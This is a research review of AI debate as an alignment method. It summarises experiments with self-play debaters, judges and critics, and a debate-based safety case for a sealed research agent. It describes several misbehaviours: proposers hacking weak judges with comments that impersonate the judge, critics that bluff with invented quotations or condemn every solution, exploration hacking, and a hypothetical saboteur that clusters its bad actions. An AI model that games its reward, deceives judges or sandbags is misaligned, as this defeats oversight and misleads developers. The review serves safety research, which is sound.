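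Experiments that train a model through debate should give more weight to the accuracy of the model's own answers than to the accuracy of the judge's verdicts, because the debates stop when training ends. The two accuracies can move in opposite directions.

### Self-play on hidden stories

In 2023, Radhakrishnan trained versions of Claude 2 at Anthropic to debate QuALITY questions, with the story hidden from the judge. According to the *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, models in earlier attempts had failed to engage with their opponents, so each debater now wrote a single statement without seeing the other's. The reward came from the raw scores, or logits, that a judge model gives the two answers before turning them into probabilities:

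reward for debater A = score for A − score for B

Debaters A and B received rewards of equal size and opposite sign. For example, if the judge is 73% sure that A is right, A receives about +1 and B about −1. The judge trained at the same time, using the answer key.

The debaters learned to win, and later versions generally beat earlier ones. The judge's accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, while a judge trained on the same questions without arguments stayed at about 67%. Both debate figures are averages over weaker and stronger debaters, so the gain came from training the judge. Stronger debaters didn't clearly make the judge more accurate, and Radhakrishnan thought the models probably weren't capable enough yet for that trend to appear.

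In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael reported the first gain in judge accuracy from training only the debaters. The debaters were copies of Llama 3 8B, a small open model. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, a much stronger model whose only disadvantage was not having the story. Before training the debaters, the researchers tuned the judge on human verdicts from the studies by Michael and Khan and their colleagues. Without this tuning, GPT-4-Turbo gave unreliable probabilities and sided with a lone consultant 72% of the time.

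The untuned judge was also easy to trick. In an earlier report on the project, *NYU Debate Training Update* (2024), Arnesen describes adding a sentence to the speech for the wrong answer. The sentence either restated the question together with that answer or copied the format of a verdict to declare that side the winner. Each trick raised the judge's error rate by ten percentage points, but neither worked on the tuned judge.

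The debaters learnt through a version of direct preference optimisation, a method that gives a model pairs of texts and makes the better text in each pair more likely, without letting the model drift too far from its starting point. It worked like this:

1. Two copies of the model debate a question for two turns, and the program picks one copy as the target.
2. Each time the target speaks, it writes two alternative speeches, and the debate continues separately from each.
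3. At the end of every branch, the judge gives its confidence in the target's answer. The reward for a speech, r, is the average over all the branches that follow from it.
4. For each pair of speeches, the program works out how strongly the model should prefer the first:

preference for speech 1 = 1 / (1 + e^(−7(r₁ − r₂)))

If one speech leads to an average confidence of 70% and the other to 50%, the model learns to prefer the first with a probability of about 80%. The debaters never see the correct answer.

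After this training, the debater won 67% of its debates against other versions of itself, up from 31%. When it debated a copy of itself, the judge was right four percentage points more often than before. The reported p-value is below 10⁻⁶, but four points is only about 17 of the 433 questions. A p-value that small must come from counting several verdicts per question, which aren't independent, so the gain is less certain than the p-value implies.

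Training also helped consultants convince the judge more often, about 50% of the time, up from 36%, but the judge became no more accurate. To find out what debate added, the researchers gave the judge the trained consultants' speeches in two new ways. The accuracy figures are averages over all stages of training.

| Protocol | What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | The case for one assigned answer | 68% |
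| Ensembled consultancy | The case for each answer separately, with the two verdicts averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both cases together, by consultants who never saw each other's speeches | 75% |
| Debate | Both cases together, by debaters who could reply | 77% |

Debate beat single consultancy by nine points, and double consultancy, which has no replies, beat single consultancy by seven. Most of the benefit therefore came from letting judges read and compare a case for each answer. Arnesen and colleagues found little evidence that rebuttals affected the verdicts.

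The opponent may have mattered more in training. Trained debaters quoted nearly twice as much of the story as they had before training. Trained consultants quoted about 70% less, though this trend was barely significant, and 98% of what they quoted in their second speeches was repetition. The researchers also used an untuned GPT-4o to judge the same models. Win rates under the two judges had a correlation of 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for consultants. The consultants seem to have learnt what appealed to one particular judge, while the debaters learnt to write arguments that another judge also found convincing.

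The preliminary results had been less favourable to debate. They came from debates with one speech per side, using 16 debaters made from four models with different best-of-N settings. The judge was more accurate with stronger debaters, but Arnesen found nearly the same trend in double consultancy, which was about as accurate as debate overall. When each side gives only one speech, the two formats look the same to the judge and differ only in how the speakers were trained.

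In the final study, which used two turns and compared successive stages of a single training run, the trend appeared under debate but not under double consultancy. The earlier trend may have appeared under both protocols because larger models find better evidence, whatever they were trained to do. Comparing stages of a single run avoids this problem because the model's size stays the same. Debate and double consultancy still differ by only two points, so there is little difference to attribute to the opponent.

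### A cheaper imitation of training

Reinforcement learning is expensive, and a run may fail because of its settings rather than because of a problem with debate. The research group Arcadia Alignment tried a substitute for reinforcement learning in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026). For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of every solution and 20 rebuttals of every critique. A weaker model, usually Qwen3.6-35B, read each exchange and estimated the probability that the solution was correct.

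From this pool, the researchers could calculate what would happen if the proposer or the critic chose the best of n samples. If N solutions rank from 1 (least convincing) to N (most convincing), the probability of choosing the one with rank k is

(k/N)^n − ((k − 1)/N)^n

With 50 solutions and n = 10, the proposer chooses the most convincing one 18% of the time, compared with 2% at random. The critic uses the same rule but favours critiques that most reduce the judge's confidence. Changing n for one player at a time shows which player's optimisation matters.

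On programming problems, optimising the proposer against the judge alone raised its win rate but lowered its accuracy, a sign of judge hacking. Adding a critic removed this effect. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on programming problems and visual puzzles, and these gains were larger than those from giving the proposer the same amount of extra text for reasoning. On formal proofs, the rebuttal lowered accuracy.

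Optimising the critic made no measurable difference to the proposer's accuracy, which improved about as much with a critique chosen at random as with the most damaging of ten. A follow-up analysis suggests that extra critiques helped mainly because averaging the judge's score over many of them made it less noisy.

This is awkward for debate, which is supposed to benefit from an opponent that tries hard to win. But each problem cost about $500, so the main experiment covered only 28 problems, too few to detect small effects. The method also optimises each problem separately, so it can't find a trick that works on every problem, the kind reinforcement learning is likely to find.

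Two of the published critiques show that a wrong calculation can convince a judge. The solution they assessed used a wrong formula for the average number of random moves needed to visit every point in a branching network. For a centre with two neighbours, the formula gives 6, but the correct answer is 5. One critique also gave the answer as 6 and concluded that the formula happened to work in this case. The judge then gave the solution a 59% chance of being correct. The other critique gave the answer as 4 and concluded that the formula was wrong, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. Arcadia Alignment presents this as a successful counterexample. The formula does fail in this case, but the judge didn't notice that the critique's answer was also wrong.

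### Critics that learnt to condemn correct solutions

Another team used actual reinforcement learning in 2026. Copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, played proposer and critic on the harder competition problems in the MATH dataset. The judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model. In the shorter version, the critic attacked the solution and the judge decided. In the longer version, the proposer replied to the criticism and the critic spoke last.

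The proposer's accuracy on new problems rose during training. With the weak judge, debate training made the proposer more accurate than training against the judge with no critic, but less accurate than training on the answer key. However, the researchers trained each version only once and put more work into the prompts for debate than into those for the run without a critic, so they treat the comparison as an illustration.

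In the longer version, the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions after about 50 training steps. The critic had learnt to denounce every solution in harsh, emotive language, whether or not it had found a mistake. Sometimes it agreed with the proposer at first and then attacked the solution in the final speech, when the proposer could no longer answer. The same thing happened more gradually when the judge was another copy of the Qwen model.

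The proposer could still improve because the training method compares several attempts at the same problem and reinforces those that did better than average. If the judge accepts 30% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones, correct solutions still get more reward on average, and the proposer learns to produce them. If the judge rejects everything, every attempt gets the same reward and the proposer learns nothing. A critic that hacks the judge may therefore do little harm at first and later stop the proposer from learning.

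### A critic that kept the judge reliable

In 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind returned to debate, this time to train the models. They used problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult school competition. The model in training was in the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that was not trained. On its own, the judge solved about 67% of the new problems. The model in training started slightly below this level and soon passed it.

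One model played both proposer and critic, and could reason in private before writing in either role. The proposer wrote a solution, and the critic read it and wrote a critique. The critique was limited to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and the critic lost reward for exceeding the limit. The judge then voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The proposer's reward, r, was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was 1 − r, so if six votes favoured the proposer, it received 0.75 and the critic received 0.25.

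For each example, the program picked one role to train. It generated any earlier turn once, sampled several versions of that role's turn, and reinforced the versions that received higher rewards. It used the correct answers only to measure progress.

The researchers compared debate with ordinary RLAIF, in which the judge saw only the solution, and with training on the answer key. These are the highest accuracy rates that each method reached on new problems:

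| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy | Lower end of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone (RLAIF) | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| Judge with a critic (debate) | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% | 75.9% |

Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between RLAIF and the answer key, but this figure is imprecise because it is the ratio of two small differences. If debate's true peak were at the lower end of its interval and the other two figures stayed the same, the share would be 23%. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are. The answer-key figure comes from a single training run, compared with three for RLAIF and four for debate.

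They think what happened after the peak matters more. Under RLAIF, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. A developer without an answer key couldn't tell when accuracy had peaked, so a method that can safely run past that point is more useful than an extra two points.

The Matthews correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth also fell steadily under RLAIF but stayed stable for much longer under debate. In the transcripts, the proposer without a critic hacked the judge by adding comments to its solutions that impersonated the judge or a critic. These comments appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The proposer also adopted an authoritative tone and declared some problems flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial.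 With a critic, the proposer still took mathematical shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed, but it didn't develop the same hacking behaviour.

Slower training may explain some of this stability. To keep the two roles in balance, the researchers cut the learning rate for debate to a quarter and used only half the examples to teach the model to write solutions. A proposer that learns more slowly will take longer to find the judge's weaknesses. But matches between earlier and later versions suggest that neither role improved much after about 40% of the training. Accuracy then held steady for the rest of the run, which slower learning doesn't obviously explain.

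Training the critic seems to have mattered in this experiment. In preliminary runs with critics that didn't learn, debate did no better than RLAIF, whereas Arcadia Alignment found that an unoptimised critic was enough. The difference may be due to how strongly the proposer was optimised against the judge. Best-of-N applies only mild optimisation pressure, and the Arcadia team averaged the judge's score over many critiques, which makes even an ordinary critic more reliable. This explanation is a guess, since neither team tested the other's setup.

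Two simpler remedies failed. When the judge compared two solutions and picked the better one, the proposer hacked the judge even faster. Requiring short, numbered steps lowered peak accuracy and made accuracy fall faster afterward.

The results also help explain why judge hacking is hard to avoid. Models trained on the answer key had a much larger gap between their reward on training problems and their reward on new ones than models trained against the judge. Cutting the training set to a fifth of its size also widened this gap far more for the answer key. Learning to persuade the judge carried over to new problems more easily than learning mathematics did. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge has much the same weaknesses on every problem, whereas mathematical skills are more specific to the question. Training on a few problems where the judge is easy to fool could therefore affect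 a model's behaviour on many others.

### Weaker judges and bluffing critics

The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, so that it was unlikely to solve the problems itself. They also tried a longer debate in which the proposer rebutted the critique. The weakened judge stayed most reliable in debates with a rebuttal, less so with only a critique, and least with no critic. The proposer's accuracy followed the same order. With the rebuttal, the weakened judge produced a proposer nearly as accurate as the one the standard judge produced with only a critique. The rebuttal did not help the standard judge.

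This result favours rebuttals more than most of the earlier experiments did, in which verdicts barely changed after the opening arguments. Rebuttals may be of little use until the critic has learnt to mislead. Late in training with the weakened judge, the critic relied mainly on bluffing. It invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the question, and emphasised these claims in bold and capital letters. Its valid objections were almost always that the proposer had copied something down wrongly. When allowed to reply, the proposer also used bold type and capitals, and accused the critic of misconduct. The judge nevertheless paid more attention to the mathematics when it saw the reply.

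Instructions to be honest made no lasting difference. Under one prompt, the critic was supposed to confirm correct solutions and raise only serious flaws. Under another, it was supposed to make the strongest case against the solution. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, when it behaved the same way under both prompts, because conceding to a correct solution earns almost nothing when the reward is 1 − r.

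Training also overrode instructions to be dishonest. Kenton and colleagues told the proposer to give wrong answers, and at first it did so clumsily. One solution included the remark, "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer." With training, the proposer stopped following the instruction, and its accuracy peaked at about the same level as without the instruction. This happened with and without a critic, so the benefit isn't specific to debate, though the judge stayed more reliable with a critic.

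A critic instructed to mislead the weakened judge claimed nonexistent errors more persistently than an ordinary critic. It did this throughout training, and the judge kept accepting the claims. The proposer's accuracy still peaked at roughly the same level as with an ordinary critic.

The researchers acknowledge that these are mild tests of misalignment. A model easily learns to ignore an instruction in its prompt when following it lowers its reward. A model that had acquired a goal through earlier training might keep it, or might hide it while earning full reward.

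A further experiment suggests a limit on how useful the critic can become. The researchers trained only the critic, which had the answer key, on solutions from a frozen model. The critic learnt reasonably well to say whether each solution was correct, but improved slowly when it had to persuade the judge of the correct verdict. The judge may have changed its verdict too rarely or too inconsistently for the critic to learn which true arguments work.

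### Why the results on judge hacking differ

In the two reinforcement learning experiments on mathematics, critics made the proposer more accurate but had opposite effects on the judge. The experiments differ in several ways:

| | Qwen debaters | Gemini debaters |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | Largely solved before training | Just under two-thirds solved at the start |
| Reasoning | 768 tokens at most | No comparable restriction |
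| Critiques | No tight word limit | 50, 100 or 150 words at most |
| Judge during training | Rejected more and more correct solutions | Stayed reliable for much longer |

Kenton and colleagues point to saturation, meaning the untrained Qwen model could already solve most of the problems and check solutions to them. They think this led the other team to restrict the model's reasoning, to leave it something to learn. If so, some of the rise in accuracy may come from the model learning to work within that limit. A critic also has few mistakes to find on easy problems, and if only rejections earn it reward, it has to attack correct solutions.

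But word limits probably matter more, because the Gemini critic also hacked the judge when it had no word limit. In preliminary runs, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, apparently because the judge was biased towards long arguments. In a blog post about the study, Kenton and colleagues add that the proposer's accuracy collapsed, and conclude that judge hacking is probably the default result of training with debate unless the rules restrict the players.

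The limits don't remove the critic's incentive to mislead. The critic still wrote in capitals and demanded that the judge reject solutions for their "catastrophic" flaws. At 150 words it became more aggressive and sometimes dominated the debate, though the proposer's accuracy held up. The critic also has a built-in advantage because it can tailor its attack to a finished solution, while the proposer has to prepare for any possible attack.

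Kenton and colleagues accept some dishonesty from the critic. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer, who argues the client's case whether or not the client is guilty. Only the proposer's first answer is kept after training, so a false objection does no harm if it leads to better solutions. This is reasonable as long as the judge can still tell good solutions from bad. The Qwen experiment shows how far that ability can decline while the proposer's accuracy is still rising, so a developer would need a way to monitor it.

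Other rules might work better than a word limit. A critic could lose reward if the proposer showed that an objection was spurious, or both sides could write their final statements at the same time so that neither had the last word. But incentives can go wrong even when the rewards carefully follow the theory. Guan and Hou studied this problem in *When Debate Fails* (2026), using reinforcement learning to train language models in a game where an estimator evaluates competing provers.

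### What checkable answers leave untested

Mathematics suits these experiments because researchers can check the judge's decisions against an answer key. But a developer with an answer key can train on it directly, and in the Gemini experiment doing so worked better than debate. Debate would be most useful for tasks without an answer key, such as open-ended research or reviewing the long record of an AI agent's work. On these tasks, a persuasive false objection may be much harder to disprove than a false claim about an equation.

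A limit of 150 words may also be too tight for them. That is enough to point out that a solution divides by zero in its fourth line, but explaining why an experiment doesn't support its conclusion could take several pages, and a critic with that much room might hack the judge. The researchers measured how each word limit affected accuracy in mathematics, but a developer couldn't count on being able to do that here.

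Scoring only the final answer also means that a solution counts as correct even if it reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning. If the critic finds a real flaw in such a solution, the judge can't simply reject the answer and may have to solve the problem itself, which removes much of the benefit of debate.

Kenton and colleagues suggest testing debate on less clear-cut tasks by training a small model with a small judge and treating a much stronger model's verdicts as the correct answers. This would reveal weaknesses that only the small judge has. But if the same argument fooled both judges, the experiment would count the mistake as a success.

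## What the results mean for debate as a way to align AI

Research that an AI system does on AI itself is one kind of work that has no answer key. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) work out what would have to be true for debate training to make such a system safe. The team, which included Irving, worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. They present their work as a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. They conclude that the argument is "not strong with current techniques".

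### From winning debates to a safe research agent

The imagined system is somewhat better than people at research and works inside an AI company. Developers send it a question, and it works for perhaps 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection, doing what would take people one or two weeks. It returns something like a research paper, and the developers then reset the data centre. The main danger is sabotage, such as faked data or a false conclusion.

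The argument has four steps:

1. Developers train the system through debate until neither debater could win much more by playing differently.
2. At that point honest answers earn the most reward, so the system is wrong in at most a small share of cases.
3. The debates continue while the system is in use, and developers keep retraining it on the verdicts. This holds the error rate below a limit, ε.
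4. In this setting, so few errors can't cause serious harm.

"Honest" here just means correct, so an innocent mistake and a deliberate lie both count as errors.

Step 2 is hard to support because nobody can check the answers directly. Buhl and colleagues therefore compare a real debate with an imaginary complete one, in which the debaters pursue every possible argument and counterargument and a judge rules on each line of argument. They assume that the complete debate would nearly always reach the truth. It would be far too long to run, but strong debaters can foresee how each line of argument would end, so a debate that follows only one should give the same result. In the same way, one game of Go is evidence of who the better player is, although it follows only one of countless possible sequences of moves.

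The argument depends on five premises, which researchers have tested very unevenly:

| Premise | What would test it | Tested so far? |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's verdicts are accurate enough | Debates on questions with known answers | By proxy, on stories, exam questions, programming and mathematics |
| Training reaches good play | Long training runs, then attempts to train a better opponent | By proxy, in a few runs with short debates |
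| The models explore enough strategies | Training models that have a reason to hold back | By a weak proxy, using models with a prompt to answer wrongly |
| Debaters can't win with obfuscated arguments | Debates under new rules, on questions where such arguments exist | By proxy, in informal debates between people that revealed the problem; support for the proposed solution is theoretical |
| The setting tolerates occasional errors | Attempts at sabotage in a realistic copy of the setting | Not at all in the debate experiments |

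### Judges with a consistent blind spot

Random mistakes by the judge should cancel out over a long training run, but a model can learn to exploit systematic ones. Accuracy, the usual measure, doesn't distinguish between the two. A judge who is right 99% of the time but always believes a certain kind of false claim could teach a model to make that claim, even though a judge who is right only 85% of the time and errs at random could still reward honesty.

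Buhl and colleagues expect good human judgment to be one of the hardest parts of the case to secure. In their plan, a model imitates human judges during training, so a developer would also have to show that the model imitates them accurately and isn't colluding with the debaters. There is little evidence that models can imitate human judges well. When Rahman and colleagues had GPT-4o imitate their participants, it matched the participant's verdict in only about two-thirds of debates, though one person's verdicts may be harder to predict than the average of many people's.

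Even a perfect judge can't help if there is no convincing argument for the truth. For example, experienced researchers may sense that a project is unpromising without being able to prove it. Barnes and Christiano believed that debate couldn't verify the arguments behind many important decisions. They thought people would have to either find a limited class of arguments in which debaters can reliably spot flaws, or be able to trust what models had learnt from data. In a 2026 interview with the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, Irving said that people often guess an answer and supply the reasoning afterwards, and that models do the same. A judge who examines the stated reasons may therefore learn little about how the model reached its answer.

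Debaters can also make convincing arguments for false claims. They might use a term in different senses at different points in an argument, as happened with "the iceberg" in OpenAI's debates. Cross-examination is meant to expose this, but the protocol Buhl and colleagues have in mind doesn't include it.

### Play that only looks good

Irving uses Go to explain how training can fail. A program trained only to beat one weak opponent learns moves that work against it, and then loses badly to a strong one. Training against a fixed judge carries the same risk, and the Gemini model that trained without a critic did learn to hack its judge.

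Debate adds an opponent that improves along with the model, but this protection is incomplete. According to Irving, AlphaGo's developers sometimes produced versions of the Go program that seemed superhuman when they played against themselves and then lost heavily to a person. The developers noticed, changed something and tried again. Two debaters with the same blind spot could also look better than they are, and there may be no outside player to reveal it. Irving worries more about failures of alignment than of capability, because developers can fix a weak model but might not get a second attempt if a very powerful model is misaligned.

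Kenton and colleagues regard their 2026 training result as evidence in favor of debate. This is reasonable, because a critic that trained alongside the proposer kept the judge reliable for much longer, whereas their 2024 test with best-of-N had been mildly discouraging. But the steady accuracy late in training shows only that the models had settled into a pattern of play, and better strategies may have been available. Buhl and colleagues suggest testing for this by freezing one debater and continuing to train the other. If the frozen debater's reward falls sharply, its opponent has found strategies that it can't counter.

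A model might also play badly on purpose. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model tries, so a model that never uses a certain counterargument will never learn to use it. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking and say they don't yet know how to rule it out. The Gemini proposer that stopped following instructions to give wrong answers must have tried correct ones often enough for training to reward them, but a model that deliberately avoided correct answers might not try them often enough for that to happen.

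### Arguments that nobody can refute

The safety case also fails if a debater can win with an argument whose flaw neither side can find. Recent experiments have seldom reported this, but that isn't strong evidence that the problem has gone away. In an online comment, Irving called the experiments since the original work "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem". He hoped for more studies with human participants and for question sets designed to bring out such arguments.

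Buhl and colleagues hope prover–estimator debate will avoid the problem. The prover breaks its conclusion into smaller claims, and the estimator gives each claim a probability without having to identify the false one. This works only if small errors in the probabilities don't change the conclusion, a condition called stability.

For example, suppose a conclusion holds only if 100 independent claims are all true. If each claim has a 99.9% chance of being true, the conclusion has a 90% chance. If each has a 99% chance, the conclusion has only a 37% chance. An error of less than one percentage point in each estimate is enough to make a likely conclusion look unlikely. Prover–estimator debate is supposed to return no answer to an unstable question. This is safe but not much use if most research questions are unstable, and nobody knows how many are.

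In 2025, Buhl and colleagues were optimistic that this protocol would work. Irving was more cautious in the 2026 interview, saying of obfuscated arguments, "We don't have a good solution to this problem." He added that other methods in which models help supervise models could have the same problem.

### How many errors are too many

The last premise compares the number of bad actions needed for sabotage, Z, with the number the system can take before the next reset. Suppose the system takes 1,000 actions per run and 0.1% of them are bad, for an average of one per run, and sabotage takes five. If errors are independent, about 0.4% of runs will contain five or more. But a system that wanted to do harm could behave perfectly in four runs out of five and take five bad actions in the fifth. The average would be the same, but it would sabotage 20% of its runs. An average error rate by itself guarantees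 only that

chance of at least Z bad actions in a run ≤ average number per run / Z

A developer would therefore need to know whether errors cluster, and the debate experiments report mainly averages.

Error rates are also still far higher than this. At its best, the Gemini model that trained with a critic was wrong on about a quarter of new mathematics problems. It probably couldn't solve most of these, since training on the answer key did only slightly better. But Buhl and colleagues assume that every error does the worst damage possible in the setting, because they can't tell which errors are harmless.

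The company also has to keep the data centre sealed, reset it after every run and keep retraining the system, which might try to interfere. Buhl and colleagues accept that the most dangerous superhuman systems probably won't be used under conditions this favourable. They hope developers could use earlier systems under these conditions to do the research that later ones require.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases in general for departing from practice in established safety-critical industries. Engineers in those industries use safety cases to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life, while alignment researchers have mostly used them to justify a finished system. This criticism applies only partly to the debate sketch, because the sketch identifies missing research before anyone has built the system.

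### Irving's case for an equal opponent, and Yudkowsky's doubt

Irving hopes debate can work because an equally able opponent can expose what a judge would miss. He told 80,000 Hours about Robert Moses, a New York official who wrote bills with hidden clauses that gave him power, which legislators noticed only after passing them. A second Moses, working against the first, would have pointed out the clauses in time. The example assumes that legislators would understand a clause once someone showed it to them. Judges don't always understand what a debater points out. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Pro, as a judge, disregarded correct rebuttals in logic problems.

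Irving doesn't expect debate to be enough by itself. He has left the institute and co-founded Resolution, a research organisation that studies several approaches. His best guess is that researchers will succeed with some combination of scalable oversight, research on the personas that models adopt and a better understanding of how models learn.

In August 2026, Irving debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that superhuman AI could be catastrophic, at the ILIAD III conference. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records Yudkowsky's opening claim that aligning superhuman AI is "kind of beyond the reach of current human institutions or their close neighbors". Irving signalled strong disagreement. More accurate judges wouldn't settle this disagreement, because the safety case also relies on a company to maintain the safeguards for as long as it uses the system.

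Irving is wary of drawing conclusions from today's experiments because he thinks they don't yet show how superhuman debaters would behave. He told 80,000 Hours that when current models argue back and forth, their accuracy falls after a couple of turns, whereas people can debate for hours and exchange dozens or even hundreds of points.

### Truthful answers may not be enough

In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, his talk of October 2024, Michael named three things that the experiments still lacked:

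- clear gains on tasks where nothing is hidden from the judge
- training that makes the model itself more truthful, as well as making the judge more accurate
- a way to choose between two wrong answers that still pushes the model towards the truth

He thought progress might require as much investment as companies put into RLHF, including a lot of human feedback, because models were still poor debaters and judges. Elasky and colleagues have since reported gains of the first kind on some tasks, and the Gemini experiment improved a model's own answers in mathematics. The remaining item has received less attention, because most experiments include a correct answer or ask only whether one solution is correct. A developer with a hard research question may have two wrong answers and be unable to tell that both are wrong.

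Michael also argues that a truthful model wouldn't automatically be aligned. We could ask such a model what it ought to do, but he thinks we don't know how to train a model to answer that question well. An overseer can check whether a model followed an instruction, but not whether the instruction expressed what the user wanted. Users can also be wrong about what they want, or a model may have manipulated them into wanting it.

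Michael proposes an experiment called specification sandwiching. It starts with people who have only a naive idea of what they want from an AI system. A second system helps them reflect and write a better description, and the experiment tests whether they later agree that their first idea was mistaken. He concedes that a system could manipulate someone into agreeing, so the researchers would need rules about which kinds of influence are acceptable. Buhl and colleagues avoid part of this problem by excluding questions that involve value judgments.

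### From short stories to research papers

Michael says reading comprehension is a stand-in for the tasks that matter, such as helping people assess a long report on public policy or a scientific experiment. Buhl and colleagues have in mind research questions that would take people 5 to 15 days, not counting time to run experiments. They point out that most earlier studies used the QuALITY stories and simple debates that did little to break arguments into smaller parts.

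The story experiments also differ from research work in where the evidence comes from. In the story experiments, the debaters quote a text that neither of them wrote, so a verified quotation is reliable evidence of what happens in the story. A research agent produces its own data, and faking data is one form of sabotage that the safety case is meant to prevent. An accurate quotation from a results file therefore doesn't show that the results are real. The opponent would need to inspect the code or repeat the experiment, and the judge would need some way to confirm what the opponent found.

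A paper can also mislead without containing a false sentence. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that debates about whether a paper's claims are true might miss this, so they also want debates about the agent's individual actions while it works. They propose holding several debates about the finished paper and using it only if it passes all of them. If each debate independently rejected 10% of sound papers, a rule requiring five passes would reject 41% of them. The extra debates also wouldn't help catch a false paper if the same trick fooled the judge every time.

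Researchers can create a partial answer key by planting errors in research papers, then test whether judges find them. In a preliminary test in November 2026, debate was little or no better than a lone judge at assessing flawed research. Experimenters can plant only the errors they can think of, while a system trained to win might find others.
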